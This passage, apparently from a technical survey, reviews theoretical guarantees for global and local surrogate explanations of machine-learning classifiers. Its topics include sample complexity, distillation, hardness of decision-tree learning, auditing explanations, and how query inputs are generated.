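A numerical feature such as income has infinitely many possible thresholds, so the number of trees is infinite and the second bound is useless. Learning theorists instead use the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that G can label in every possible way. One-split trees on income can label two applicants in all four ways. With three applicants, no such tree can approve the lowest and highest earners and decline the one in between, so the VC dimension is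 2.

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, quotes the standard result. For small ε and δ, the number of labelled inputs needed to choose a member of G within ε of the best is

$$\frac{c_1}{\varepsilon^2}\big(V + \ln(1/\delta)\big) \;\le\; m \;\le\; \frac{c_2}{\varepsilon^2}\big(V + \ln(1/\delta)\big)$$

where V is the VC dimension of G and c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. The labels can come from queries. If V is infinite, no finite number of inputs is enough for every distribution and labelling. Trees of unlimited size are an example, since they can give every queried applicant a separate leaf and match any sample perfectly, whatever f does elsewhere.

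Finite VC dimension is also one of the conditions in Watson and Floridi's explanation game, an idealised account of how somebody comes to understand a classifier. Bob fits a surrogate g to f's outputs. Alice asks what g would return if certain features were different, and continues until she can predict the answers herself. The players score the explanation on accuracy (how well g matches f), simplicity (how well Alice's own model matches g) and relevance (how much Alice expects to gain from the best decision open to her). They almost surely reach a set of explanations that cannot improve on one score without getting worse on another if three conditions hold:

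1. Bob's surrogate class and the set of models that Alice can form both have finite VC dimension.
2. Every change that Alice asks about has a single effect that the players can work out from what they know.
3. Alice is rational and consistently updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Finite VC dimension makes the measured error of g converge to its true error as the number of queries grows, so the accuracy score becomes reliable. Together with the second condition, it also makes the simplicity score reliable. The third condition ensures that Alice has a best decision, so that relevance is well defined.

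None of this guarantees small errors. Watson and Floridi note that every explanation in the final set may be worse than Alice is willing to accept. If so, she and Bob have to lower their standards or start again, perhaps with a different surrogate class. The conditions also don't specify how many queries the players need. Query access is enough unless Alice asks about something that f does not take as input, in which case the second condition may fail.

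### Known labels and unknown inputs

Sometimes an analyst can easily make many queries but has few realistic inputs. A hospital might give an analyst a copy of its diagnostic model but only 500 patient records. The analyst can find f's label for any record they invent, but does not know which records are common.

Ben-David and Ben-David (2011), in *Learning a Classifier when the Labeling Is Known*, studied this situation in its pure form. The learner knows f completely and receives unlabelled inputs from an unknown distribution μ. The task is to find a member of G that disagrees with f as rarely as possible under μ. For every class G that can be learned in this way, the number of inputs needed falls into one of three regimes:

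- **0.** If G contains every possible labelling, for example, the learner can return f itself without seeing any inputs.
- **Order 1/ε.** Halving the permitted error doubles the number of inputs.
- **At least order 1/ε².** Halving the permitted error at least quadruples it.

Which regime applies depends on whether there is some f for which every surrogate in G is wrong somewhere and different surrogates are wrong about different inputs. If there is, the number of queries can reach order 1/ε². For example, if one tree is wrong only about young patients and another only about old ones, the better tree is the one that is wrong about the smaller group. If the groups make up 49% and 51% of patients, the analyst needs about 6,800 patients to pick the better tree with 95% confidence, even though they know exactly where each tree is wrong. Depth-three trees on 20 features belong to this regime.

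The theorem gives the learner f in full, which amounts to unlimited queries, whereas an analyst may see f's labels only for the sampled inputs. Ben-David and Urner (2014) showed in *The sample complexity of agnostic learning under deterministic labels* that, even though a deterministic f has no label noise, whether order 1/ε labelled inputs are enough depends on the class G. For any VC dimension V, some classes need only about V/ε labelled inputs and others need at least order V/ε². For some classes, V/ε is enough only if the learner may return a function outside G, and a learner that has to return a member of G needs order V/ε². A surrogate normally has to come from G because functions outside it may be unreadable, so requiring readability can also increase the number of queries.

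### PAC-distillation

Boix-Adserà's theory extends the known-labels model. It builds on PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), an influential novelty of Valiant's model was the central role it gave to both computing time and the amount of data.

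In PAC-distillation there is a source class F, such as neural networks of a certain shape, and a target class, which is G here. The algorithm receives f itself, including all the weights if f is a network, and m unlabelled inputs from an unknown distribution μ. It distils F into G if, for every f in F and every μ, it returns a g such that

$$\text{ordinary:}\quad \Pr\big[R_\mu(g) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge 1-\delta \qquad\qquad \text{agnostic:}\quad \Pr\Big[R_\mu(g) - \min_{g' \in G} R_\mu(g') \le \varepsilon\Big] \ge 1-\delta$$

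Ordinary distillation is impossible if every member of G is far from f. Agnostic distillation only requires a surrogate nearly as good as the best in G, so it limits estimation error but not approximation error. The known-labels model is agnostic distillation where F contains every possible labelling.

Boix-Adserà calls distillation perfect when it can achieve any error ε > 0 with any failure probability δ > 0. When perfect distillation is possible and the set of possible inputs is countable, ⌈ln(1/δ)/ε⌉ inputs are enough. For ε = 0.02 and 95% confidence, that is 150 inputs, whatever the size of F and G.

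For example, suppose f approves everyone, and each surrogate in G declines applicants whose debts exceed its limit, a whole number of pounds. No surrogate matches f exactly, but raising the limit never makes the match worse. The analyst can draw 150 applicants and set the limit at the largest debt among them. The chance that this surrogate disagrees with f on more than 2% of all applicants is at most 0.98<sup>150</sup>, just under 5%.

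The result has limited use for readable surrogates. When the number of possible inputs is finite, as with 20 yes-or-no features, perfect distillation is possible only if G already contains every f in F. The analyst then needs no inputs, only a way to rewrite f as a member of G. A typical neural network is not equivalent to any depth-three tree, so the theorem does not apply to distilling one into such a tree. It also does not apply if the surrogate has to grow as ε shrinks. The definition gives the algorithm the model's weights, but the proof uses only f's outputs on a finite (possibly enormous) list of inputs, so unlimited query access would be enough.

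The agnostic case can need far more inputs, even when f is a single known function. In Boix-Adserà's proof, f declines everyone and the possible inputs form pairs. Each surrogate wrongly approves exactly one member of every pair, and G contains one surrogate for each way of choosing them. The best surrogate is wrong about the rarer member of each pair, so the algorithm has to learn which member of each pair is rarer. With N possible inputs, an algorithm that makes fewer than N/(40,000ε²) draws has at least a 1/70 chance of missing the target under some distribution. For 20 binary features and ε = 0.01, that is about 262,000 draws, or one for every four possible inputs. Having the model's weights would not reduce this number, because f is already known.

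That G has 2<sup>N/2</sup> members, and nobody would choose it for an explanation. The earlier bound still applies to small trees, since knowing f can only make the task easier. The lower bound shows only that knowing f doesn't always reduce the number of queries by much.

In a precise logical sense, no quantity like the VC dimension can determine how many samples agnostic distillation needs. Boix-Adserà first tried discarding every surrogate that another one beats or equals on all inputs, and taking the VC dimension of the remaining surrogates' error patterns. This gives an upper bound, but in one of the paper's examples it is infinite even though the algorithm needs no inputs. Fan Chen and Alexander Rakhlin then pointed out that the problem is equivalent to one for which earlier work had ruled out any such dimension.

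### Functions of a few features

These sample bounds don't account for computing time. Queries can greatly reduce it, for example when f is a k-junta, a function that depends on only k of its d features. If f is a neural network that computes a 5-junta of 1,000 yes-or-no features, there are about 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> sets of five features that could be the right one. Theorists conjecture that the time needed to find the right set from noisy random examples grows roughly as d<sup>k</sup>.

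With queries, the analyst can search by halving:

1. Find two inputs to which f gives different labels.
2. Take half of the features on which they differ, copy their values from one input to the other, and query the result. Its label differs from that of one of the original two inputs, so keep that pair.
3. Repeat until the two inputs differ in a single feature, which f must use. With 1,000 features this takes about ten queries.
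4. Look for further features in the same way, then query all 2<sup>k</sup> combinations of the ones found.

Boix-Adserà cites a theorem by Bshouty and Costa that, for a function f promised to be a k-junta, the number of queries grows only as k log d + 2<sup>k</sup> log(1/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the result matches f on every input, so the guarantee does not depend on Q. The theorem requires query access to f but not its weights. Without the k-junta promise, f could behave differently on some combination the analyst never queried.

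Someone with only a log of f's past outputs, as ProPublica had with COMPAS, cannot search like this. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) gives new evidence that learning is harder without the ability to choose queries. If a lattice problem used in cryptography is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from random examples all decision trees with as many leaves as there are features, even if it may return any kind of predictor instead of a tree.

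### Small trees are hard to find, even with queries

Queries do not remove the difficulty for trees in general. In *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) studied a function f that some tree with s leaves computes exactly. The algorithm may query f and also receives random labelled inputs from a distribution. It must return a tree with at most s leaves that disagrees with f on at most a small constant fraction of inputs from that distribution. If a fast algorithm could always do this, fast randomised algorithms would exist for every problem in NP, which few theorists believe.

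The proof starts from a graph, which is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. A vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard. Koch and colleagues turn the graph into a function with one yes-or-no feature per point, which returns 1 when the points marked "yes" are exactly the two ends of some line. A tree can compute this function by testing the points of a vertex cover one after another, because if they are all "no", the marked points can't be the ends of a line. A small cover therefore gives a small tree. They also prove that if the graph has no small cover, every tree that agrees closely with a padded version of the function is larger. Fast tree extraction would therefore solve the vertex cover problem.

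Queries do not help because answering one about this f requires only the list of lines. The result also holds when the algorithm receives a full description of f and of the distribution, so having the model's weights does not help in general either. It also applies to the usual situation, in which f is not a small tree, because an algorithm that found the best small surrogate for every f would also find it when f is a small tree.

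Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, proved that the task stays NP-hard even if the returned tree may be larger than necessary by a constant factor, such as two. They mention converting a trained model into a tree as one reason to study learners that can make queries.

Fitting g is NP-hard if Bob's surrogates are small trees. These results therefore qualify Watson and Floridi's remark that the only potentially NP-hard part of the explanation game is choosing which features to use when describing the inputs to Alice.

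The hardness results concern trees whose size grows with the number of features, so they often don't apply to trees small enough for people to read. For depth three and 20 binary features, the analyst does not have to try all 3.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> trees. Once the root is fixed, the best subtree on each side can be found independently, and the same holds one level down. This leaves 20 × 2 × 20 × 2 × 20 = 32,000 candidate splits at the bottom level, which a laptop can check against 37,800 queries in seconds. The search is then certain to find the best-fitting tree, so it adds no error. For larger problems, Vidal and Ferry note that NP-hardness does not make a problem intractable in practice, and that the best solvers for one broad family of optimisation problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

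*A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning* (2025) observes that the VC dimension determines how many examples are enough for every input distribution, but that computing time may also depend on the distribution's complexity, since many hardness proofs encode a difficult problem in the distribution. An analyst who chooses Q can avoid such distributions. When all combinations of yes-or-no features are equally likely, a 2022 algorithm by Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan finds small trees from queries in almost polynomial time.

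*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) restates the version of that algorithm that surrogates need, in which f is not itself a small tree. It also gives a slower algorithm that tests whether the inputs look uniform enough for the guarantee to hold, and can reject them if they do not. Data on real applicants would probably fail such a test, because features like income and debt are related.

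### Using the model's weights

To get a fast algorithm for trees, Boix-Adserà adds an assumption about the network's internal activations (the outputs of its neurons). Each path from the root of a tree corresponds to a combined condition, such as "has a job and owns no house". The linear representation assumption is that, for each path, some weighted sum of the activations equals 1 when the path's condition holds and 0 when it does not. The norm of the weights in each sum must also be below some limit τ.

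The algorithm starts with an empty path and extends it one condition at a time. It tries to approximate each candidate path with a weighted sum of the network's activations on random inputs, and drops the path if no sum with small weights comes close. It then searches the surviving paths for the tree that agrees with f most often under μ. Boix-Adserà proves that a network cannot represent very many paths with small weights, which keeps the search manageable.

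The table compares the guarantees for an f that some tree with d features, s leaves and depth r computes exactly.

| Method | Access to f | Inputs | Time | Leaves in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | random labelled inputs | any distribution | 2<sup>O(d)</sup> | s |
| Ehrenfeucht and Haussler, 1989 | random labelled inputs | any distribution | d<sup>O(log s)</sup> | up to d<sup>O(log s)</sup> |
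| Blanc and others, 2022 | queries | uniform | poly(d) · s<sup>O(log log s)</sup> | s |
| Boix-Adserà, with the linear assumption | activations | uniform | polynomial in d and s | s |
| Boix-Adserà, with the linear assumption | activations | any distribution | polynomial in d, s and 2<sup>r</sup> | s |

For an arbitrary distribution, the factor 2<sup>r</sup> is harmless if the tree is balanced, because its depth r is then about log₂ s. But a lopsided tree with 50 leaves can have a depth of 49, and 2<sup>49</sup> is over 500 trillion.

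Boix-Adserà tested the method on networks trained to compute random trees with 100 features. For trees of depth five, the most thorough search fitted about 540,000 weighted sums, 0.02% of the number an exhaustive search would need. It recovered four of the five trees essentially perfectly and matched the fifth on 97% of inputs. This shows that networks can satisfy the assumption, but there was no approximation error because these networks had learned small trees. A network trained on loan records may not represent any small tree.

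*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) applies the same approach where f is a large pretrained model and g is a small graph neural network for problems such as finding good routes. The assumption is again that a linear function of f's internal representation captures the solution. A graph neural network is usually too complicated for a person to read, so the result concerns compression rather than explanation.

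## What can be guaranteed for local surrogates

The bounds for global surrogates concern one surrogate g and one distribution. A bank that explains every decision with a local surrogate has a separate surrogate g<sub>x</sub> for each applicant x. Each has its own neighbourhood N<sub>x</sub>, a distribution over inputs near x, so inputs used to test one surrogate may be useless for testing another.

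When the analyst chooses N<sub>x</sub>, as in LIME and GLIME, a guarantee depends mainly on making enough queries. The analyst can draw as many inputs as they like from N<sub>x</sub>, which might be a bell curve around x, and label them with f. Checking one surrogate to within 0.02 with 95% confidence takes 4,600 fresh queries, the same as for a global surrogate. Checking 10,000 surrogates so that all are within 0.02 at once, with the same confidence, takes about 16,100 queries for each, or 161 million in total. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, therefore see no interesting question about generalisation in this case.

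MAPLE, which Gregory Plumb and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead aims to describe f on realistic inputs near x, which nobody can generate at will without knowing the data distribution P. MAPLE therefore takes one sample of m real inputs, labels it with f, and reuses it for every surrogate, giving more weight to the inputs near x. If only three people in the sample resemble an applicant, the surrogate for that applicant is fitted mostly to those three, and it may fit them well but fail on the next similar person. More queries to f don't help, because the analyst has no more realistic inputs to submit.

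### Neighbourhood fidelity and mirrored neighbourhood fidelity

The usual score for a collection of local surrogates is neighbourhood fidelity (NF). Li and colleagues propose a variant, mirrored neighbourhood fidelity (MNF), which swaps the roles of x and its neighbour x′:

$$\mathrm{NF} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\big[(f(x') - g_x(x'))^2\big] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{MNF} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\big[(f(x) - g_{x'}(x))^2\big]$$

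NF and MNF are both errors, despite the word "fidelity" in their names, so lower values are better. NF measures the error of the surrogate fitted at a real input when it is applied to altered inputs nearby. MNF measures the error on the real input of surrogates fitted at nearby points, which may be unrealistic.

NF and MNF can favour very different surrogates. In an example from Li and colleagues, f(x) = x₁ − βx₁x₂², and x₂ is 0 for every real input, so f returns x₁ on real data. Let N<sub>x</sub> be a normal distribution around x with a standard deviation of 1 in both features. Among linear functions without a constant term, the one with the lowest NF has a slope of 1 − β on x₁. With β = 3 the slope is −2, which has the wrong sign for every real input. The surrogate with the lowest MNF has a slope of 1.

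MNF tests surrogates only on real inputs, so it cannot show whether f relies on a feature or on another feature that always has the same value. Where real inputs are sparse, a surrogate with a low MNF may mostly reflect how f treats more common cases some distance away. Li and colleagues warn that this could matter in medicine, where the stakes may be highest in rare cases.

### The disjointedness factor

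For methods like MAPLE, the question is whether a low MNF on the sample implies a low MNF on new inputs. Suppose f's outputs lie between −B and B, and that the analyst has fixed f and the neighbourhoods without using the sample. Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every collection of local surrogates satisfies

$$\mathrm{MNF} \;\le\; \widehat{\mathrm{MNF}} + 8B\,\rho\,\mathcal{R}\,\ln m + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

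The first term on the right is the average over the m sampled inputs. 𝓡 is the Rademacher complexity of the local surrogate class, which measures how well functions in that class can fit random labels of +1 and −1. For linear functions with bounded weights, 𝓡 shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

The remaining quantity, ρ, is the disjointedness factor. Writing p<sub>i</sub> for the density of the neighbourhood around the i-th sampled input, it is

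$$\rho = \int \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(x')^2}\;dx'$$

If all the neighbourhoods are identical, the integrand is their common density and ρ = 1. If no two overlap, only one density is above zero at any point, so each of the m neighbourhoods contributes 1/√m and ρ = √m. Li and colleagues work out a simplified intermediate case in which every neighbourhood spreads evenly over a share q of the data. There ρ = 1/√q, so the product of ρ and 1/√m is 1/√(qm), where qm is the number of sampled inputs in each neighbourhood. The table gives the values for m = 10,000.

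| Share of the data in each neighbourhood | Sampled inputs in each | ρ | ρ/√m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 100 | 1 |

When ρ is 100, it cancels the benefit of having 10,000 inputs, because each surrogate has only about one input to itself. When ρ is 10, each surrogate has about 100 inputs, and more data still helps. If the analyst collects 40,000 inputs and keeps the neighbourhoods at 1% of the data, ρ stays at 10 and ρ/√m falls to 0.05. If they instead shrink the neighbourhoods until each again holds a single input, ρ rises to 200 and the ratio stays at 1.

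The bound describes this rate but is far too loose to give a useful number. With B = 1, 𝓡 = 1/√m and ρ = 10, the middle term is about 7.4 for 10,000 inputs, although the squared difference between two outputs cannot exceed 4. Reducing this term to 0.1 at the same ρ would take about 240 million inputs. The bound also concerns the average over all inputs, so it guarantees nothing about any single applicant. It covers MAPLE only indirectly, since MAPLE minimises an error closer to NF.

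Li and colleagues tested the theory on neural networks trained on several regression datasets, using linear surrogates and bell-shaped neighbourhoods of different widths. At some widths ρ grew only as about m<sup>0.2</sup> without a sharp rise in MNF, so ρ/√m shrinks as m<sup>−0.3</sup> and halves with ten times as much data. They also fitted surrogates on one half of the held-out data and tested them on the other. MNF was higher on the test half, and on most datasets the gap narrowed as the neighbourhoods widened. Widening always raised the error on the fitting half but lowered it on the test half over some ranges, so the narrowest neighbourhood was not the best for new inputs. The bound is of little use for images because neighbourhoods of any practical width hardly overlap.

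The same paper has another theorem, with very similar terms, about f's accuracy, measured against the true outcomes y. The expected squared error of f on new cases is at most four times its error on its training data, plus multiples of the MNF and a term containing ρ. A classifier that simple surrogates can match over wide neighbourhoods is therefore less likely to have overfitted. A close local surrogate is still not evidence that f is accurate, because the bound includes f's training error, which may be large.

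### Consistency and sufficiency

MNF applies to surrogates that return numbers. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two other measures for rule-based explanations. Let e(x) be the explanation for x, and let x′ be another input drawn from μ.

$$\text{consistency}(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big[f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\big]$$

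$$\text{sufficiency}(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big[f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x) \text{ applies to } x'\big]$$

Consistency compares inputs that received the same explanation. Sufficiency also counts inputs that satisfy the explanation but received a different one. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Another photograph with a zebra might get the explanation "contains a baobab tree". This second photograph counts towards the sufficiency of the zebra explanation but not its consistency.

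Dasgupta and colleagues computed both for a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They explained its prediction for a 38-year-old male farm worker using two anchors with different precision thresholds.

| | Precision threshold 0.5 | Precision threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Records given this anchor | 2,364 | 53 |
| Of these, with the same prediction | 2,364 | 53 |
| Consistency | 1.00 | 1.00 |
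| Records that satisfy this anchor | 7,438 | 1,690 |
| Of these, with the same prediction | 7,049 | 1,655 |
| Sufficiency | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The first anchor has perfect consistency even though 389 people who satisfy it get the opposite prediction, because the method gave all of them other anchors. Somebody who knows only the man's anchor and wants to apply it to a colleague needs the sufficiency figure, which for anchors is the same as precision.

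For a decision tree the two measures are equal, because an explanation is a path to a leaf and every input satisfies exactly one path. They are stricter than the fidelity used for global surrogates, because fidelity compares each input with the majority label of its leaf, while consistency compares two random inputs from the same leaf. In the example with 1,000 sampled applicants, the tree agreed with f on about 90% of inputs after its second split, but its consistency was only 0.83.

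Neither measure is enough on its own. An explanation that highlights every word of a film review is perfectly consistent, since only identical reviews share it, but it is useless. Its consistency also cannot be checked from a sample, because no two reviews get the same explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues' estimator scores an input as zero if no other sampled input shares its explanation, so it gave this method 0.0 on both measures. On the same reviews, Anchors scored 0.54 for consistency and 0.61 for sufficiency, and always highlighting the first word scored 0.37 and 0.48.

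The sample therefore has to grow with the number of different explanations. In another experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues used decision trees as both the classifier and its explanation, so the true value was exactly 1. A very small sample gave an accurate estimate for a tree with 64 leaves, but for one with 2,048 leaves the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 inputs. They also prove that when every input has its own explanation, no finite sample can distinguish an explainer with consistency and sufficiency of 1 from one with 0.5 for both. Rounding the explanations can help. The true consistency of unrounded SHAP values is always 1, but the estimate on the income data was 0.02, and it rose to 0.95 when the researchers rounded the values to one decimal place.

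### Auditing explanations from outside

A company that has to justify its hiring decisions controls both the classifier and the explanations, and it may prefer explanations that make it look fair. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyses how many cases an outsider needs to check the explanations. The auditor might be a group of rejected applicants who pool the decisions and explanations they received. They see n inputs drawn from μ, the label f gave each input, and the explanation of each label, but they cannot choose the inputs.

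An explanation here is a pair (R<sub>x</sub>, g<sub>x</sub>), where R<sub>x</sub> is a region around x and g<sub>x</sub> is a simple classifier meant to match f inside it. An anchor has this form, with a box as its region and a constant as its classifier. SHAP does not, because it specifies no region. Three quantities describe the problem:

$$\ell(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big[g_x(x') \ne f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\big] \qquad L_\gamma = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[\ell(x) \ge \gamma\big] \qquad \lambda = \inf_x \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big[x' \in R_x\big]$$

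The local loss ℓ(x) is the share of inputs in the region that the explanation gets wrong. The auditor wants to know L<sub>γ</sub>, the share of explanations whose local loss is at least γ. If γ = 0.1 and L<sub>γ</sub> = 0.2, a fifth of the explanations are wrong about at least 10% of the inputs in their regions. The locality λ is the share of the data in the smallest region.

Small regions make auditing hard. Suppose the auditor never sees two inputs in the same region, and half of all inputs contradict the explanation for their region. Perhaps every explanation is wrong half the time, or perhaps half of them are always right and the other half always wrong. With γ = 0.3, L<sub>γ</sub> is 100% in the first case and 50% in the second, yet the auditor's data look the same. Two inputs per region would separate these two cases, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct others that remain indistinguishable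 until some region contains a number of inputs of the order of 1/ε, where ε is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances (one for γ and one for L<sub>γ</sub>). They prove that for any auditor, and any μ in which at least one feature varies continuously, there are a classifier and a set of anchor-like explanations for which the estimate fails with probability at least 1/3 if

$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1 - c_1\varepsilon}}$$

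where c₀ and c₁ are constants. The proof assumes small tolerances and a λ below the square of the tolerance for L<sub>γ</sub>. The number of cases needed in the worst case therefore grows almost as fast as 1/λ.

A simple method comes close to this limit. The auditor sets some explanations aside to test, counts how often each one is wrong about the other inputs in its region, and reports the share of explanations whose loss exceeds γ. Ignoring logarithms, the method needs on the order of 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) samples, where ε₁ is the relative tolerance for γ and ε₂ is the tolerance for L<sub>γ</sub>. With γ = 0.1, ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 0.05 and 95% confidence, it needs about 55,800 inputs in each tested region.

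In high dimensions λ can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and f assigns one label to the middle sphere and the other to the inner and outer spheres. Each explanation is a linear classifier on a ball. For a point on the outer sphere, either the explanation is wrong about at least a sixth of its region, or the region holds at most 3<sup>1−d</sup> of the data, which is less than one input in a billion when d = 20.

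The conclusion changes if the auditor can query f freely and draw inputs from μ inside any chosen region. By Hoeffding's inequality, they can then reach the same precision for any λ by testing 876 explanations with about 55,800 queries each.

| Share of the data in the smallest region | Cases needed without free queries | Free queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6 million | 49 million |
| One in a million | 56 billion | 49 million |
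| 3<sup>−19</sup> (20 features) | 65 trillion | 49 million |

For large regions the auditor without free queries needs fewer cases, because each case can test many overlapping explanations. For small regions free queries are far better, but they rest on the strong assumption that the auditor can draw realistic inputs inside the region. An auditor who has only a list of past applicants may have no applicants in a region that holds a millionth of the data. They could invent inputs spread evenly over the region, but they would then measure the loss on a distribution other than μ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that greater access could overcome the obstacle, but not what kind of access is needed. They also stress that a low L<sub>γ</sub> is a minimum requirement, since an explanation can match f within its region and still mislead in other ways.

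### Searching for the region where an explanation holds

LIME does not state the region in which its explanations hold. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that searches for such a region using only queries to the classifier. It defines the fidelity of a local surrogate g<sub>x</sub> to the classifier f at an input x′ as 1 − |f(x′) − g<sub>x</sub>(x′)|, and looks for the largest cube centred on x in which fidelity is at least θ everywhere.

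1. Start with a cube of some half-width w (the distance from x to each face).
2. Draw inputs from the part of the cube not yet certified, and query f on them.
3. If every fidelity is at least θ, certify the cube and try a larger one. Otherwise, try a half-width midway between the last certified one and the one that failed.
4. Repeat a fixed number of times, and return the largest certified cube.

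The search can go wrong if it misses a pocket of low fidelity. Let φ* be the true lowest fidelity in the cube and φ̂ the lowest that the search has found. If the search draws n inputs uniformly from a part of the cube, and F(v) is the share of that part with fidelity of at most v, then

$$\Pr\big[\hat\varphi - \varphi^* \le \varepsilon\big] \ge 1 - e^{-nF(\varphi^* + \varepsilon)}$$

To prove this, let F be the fraction of the volume where fidelity is within ε of its lowest value. A random query misses this region with probability 1 − F, so n queries all miss it with probability (1 − F)<sup>n</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−nF</sup>. With 5,000 queries, the probability of hitting a region that makes up 0.1% of the volume is at least 99.3%, but even 10,000 queries have only about a 1% chance of hitting one that makes up a millionth.

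The guarantee assumes nothing about f, but it depends on F, which is unknown. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate F by fitting a smooth curve to the sampled fidelities. The curve gives little information about any small region that the sample missed entirely, which is where an accurate estimate matters most.

The search was tested on an artificial function whose correct half-width is 1/d, where d is the number of features. With ten features and ten queries per round, one version of the search returned an average half-width of 0.142, well above the correct 0.1, so it certified regions where the explanation fails. With 10,000 queries per round, two versions averaged 0.1 and the third averaged 0.117. The two more elaborate versions cluster their queries around random points, and one of them then concentrates on the clusters with the lowest fidelity. That version did best on images with tens of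 thousands of features, while uniform sampling was enough for up to about 100 features.

On credit data with θ = 0.75, the certified regions for LIME were usually larger than those for SHAP, but one LIME explanation had no valid region because its fidelity was below 0.75 at x. Dhurandhar and colleagues reused certified LIME explanations for other applicants inside the same region, which saved about 80% of the queries. They counted an applicant as inside if the 60% of features that LIME ranked highest fell within the cube, so some of these applicants may lie outside it on the other features.

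The analyst can get a guarantee without any sampling error if they know how fast f can change. Suppose f's output changes by at most l per unit of distance, g<sub>x</sub> is linear with weight vector a, and g<sub>x</sub>(x) = f(x). Then

$$|f(x') - g_x(x')| \;\le\; |f(x') - f(x)| + |g_x(x) - g_x(x')| \;\le\; (l + \lVert a \rVert)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

so fidelity is at least θ at every distance up to (1 − θ)/(l + ‖a‖). With θ = 0.75, l = 2 and ‖a‖ = 0.5, the explanation holds within a distance of 0.1, and the analyst needs no queries to know this. A random forest has no such l, because its output jumps at every threshold.

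### What an explanation can rule out

More recent theory suggests that certainty requires some assumption of this kind. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start from the set of functions that a user thinks f could be. Learning f(x) narrows the set, and learning the explanation may narrow it further. They call the explanation informative if it reduces the number of output patterns that the remaining functions can produce on some random samples of other inputs.

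By this definition, the gradient of f at x is uninformative if f could be any differentiable function. Changing such a function only in a tiny area around x can give it the required gradient without affecting its outputs on the sample. SHAP values and anchors with a precision below 1 are uninformative if f could be a decision tree of any depth. For example, if an anchor has a precision of 95%, a deep enough tree can put any ten other applicants in tiny leaves of their own and give them any labels while keeping the precision at exactly 95%. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of such explanations remains uninformative if the anchors don't overlap. They treat LIME only as a variant of gradient explanations.

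The theorem concerns what a user can rule out with certainty, so it is compatible with the probabilistic guarantees. A user who knows that an anchor has 95% precision can still predict f's label for a random applicant in the box and be right 95% of the time. Günther and colleagues leave a high-probability version of the theorem to future work.

Explanations become informative when the user knows that f is simple enough. Gradients are informative if they are bounded and cannot change too quickly, and SHAP values and anchors are informative if f is a tree of limited depth. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is informative for trees of any depth, but no finite number of queries can establish that precision when features are continuous. Queries alone also cannot establish a limit on how fast f changes, so someone with access to f's internals would have to supply that limit along with the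 explanation.

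## The choice of query inputs and errors outside them

The probabilistic guarantees for surrogates hold for inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and the analyst often has to invent those inputs. To explain a lending decision, the analyst might add noise to the applicant's record, look up similar applicants, or train another model to generate artificial ones. The table compares five ways of generating inputs.

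| Method | What it keeps | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise on each feature | the spread of each feature | relations between features, and limits such as "not below zero" |
| Noise with the data's covariance | spreads and correlations | limits, whole numbers and curved relations |
| Resampled real records | every relation within a record | nothing within a record, but it adds no new inputs |
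| Learned generative model | the patterns that the model has learned | limits and rules that it has not learned |
| Constraint-based sampler | every rule that the user states | how common each combination is, and any unstated rule |

### Adding noise

Burger compared the two kinds of noise on reference data with two features correlated at 0.95. A point counted as low-density if the data's density there was below the 10th percentile for genuine points, so about 10% of genuine points also counted. Burger ran a similar test on pairs of features from a breast cancer dataset, using distances to real cases instead of a known density. The noise scale was a multiple of each feature's standard deviation.

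| Features | Correlation | Noise scale | Low-density, independent noise | Low-density, covariance preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pair | 0.95 | 0.25 | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Synthetic pair | 0.95 | 0.50 | 38.3% | 1.2% |
| Synthetic pair | 0.95 | 1.00 | 66.8% | 17.7% |
| Radius and perimeter | 0.998 | 0.35 | 66.4% | 11.7% |
| Radius and texture | 0.31 | 0.35 | 7.5% | 7.3% |

With a correlation of 0.95, the two features of a real data point typically differ by about 0.32 standard deviations. Independent noise at a scale of 0.5 typically changes that difference by about 0.71, enough to push many points out of the narrow band where the data lie. For radius and texture, which are only weakly related, the kind of noise Burger used made almost no difference.

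### Impossible records

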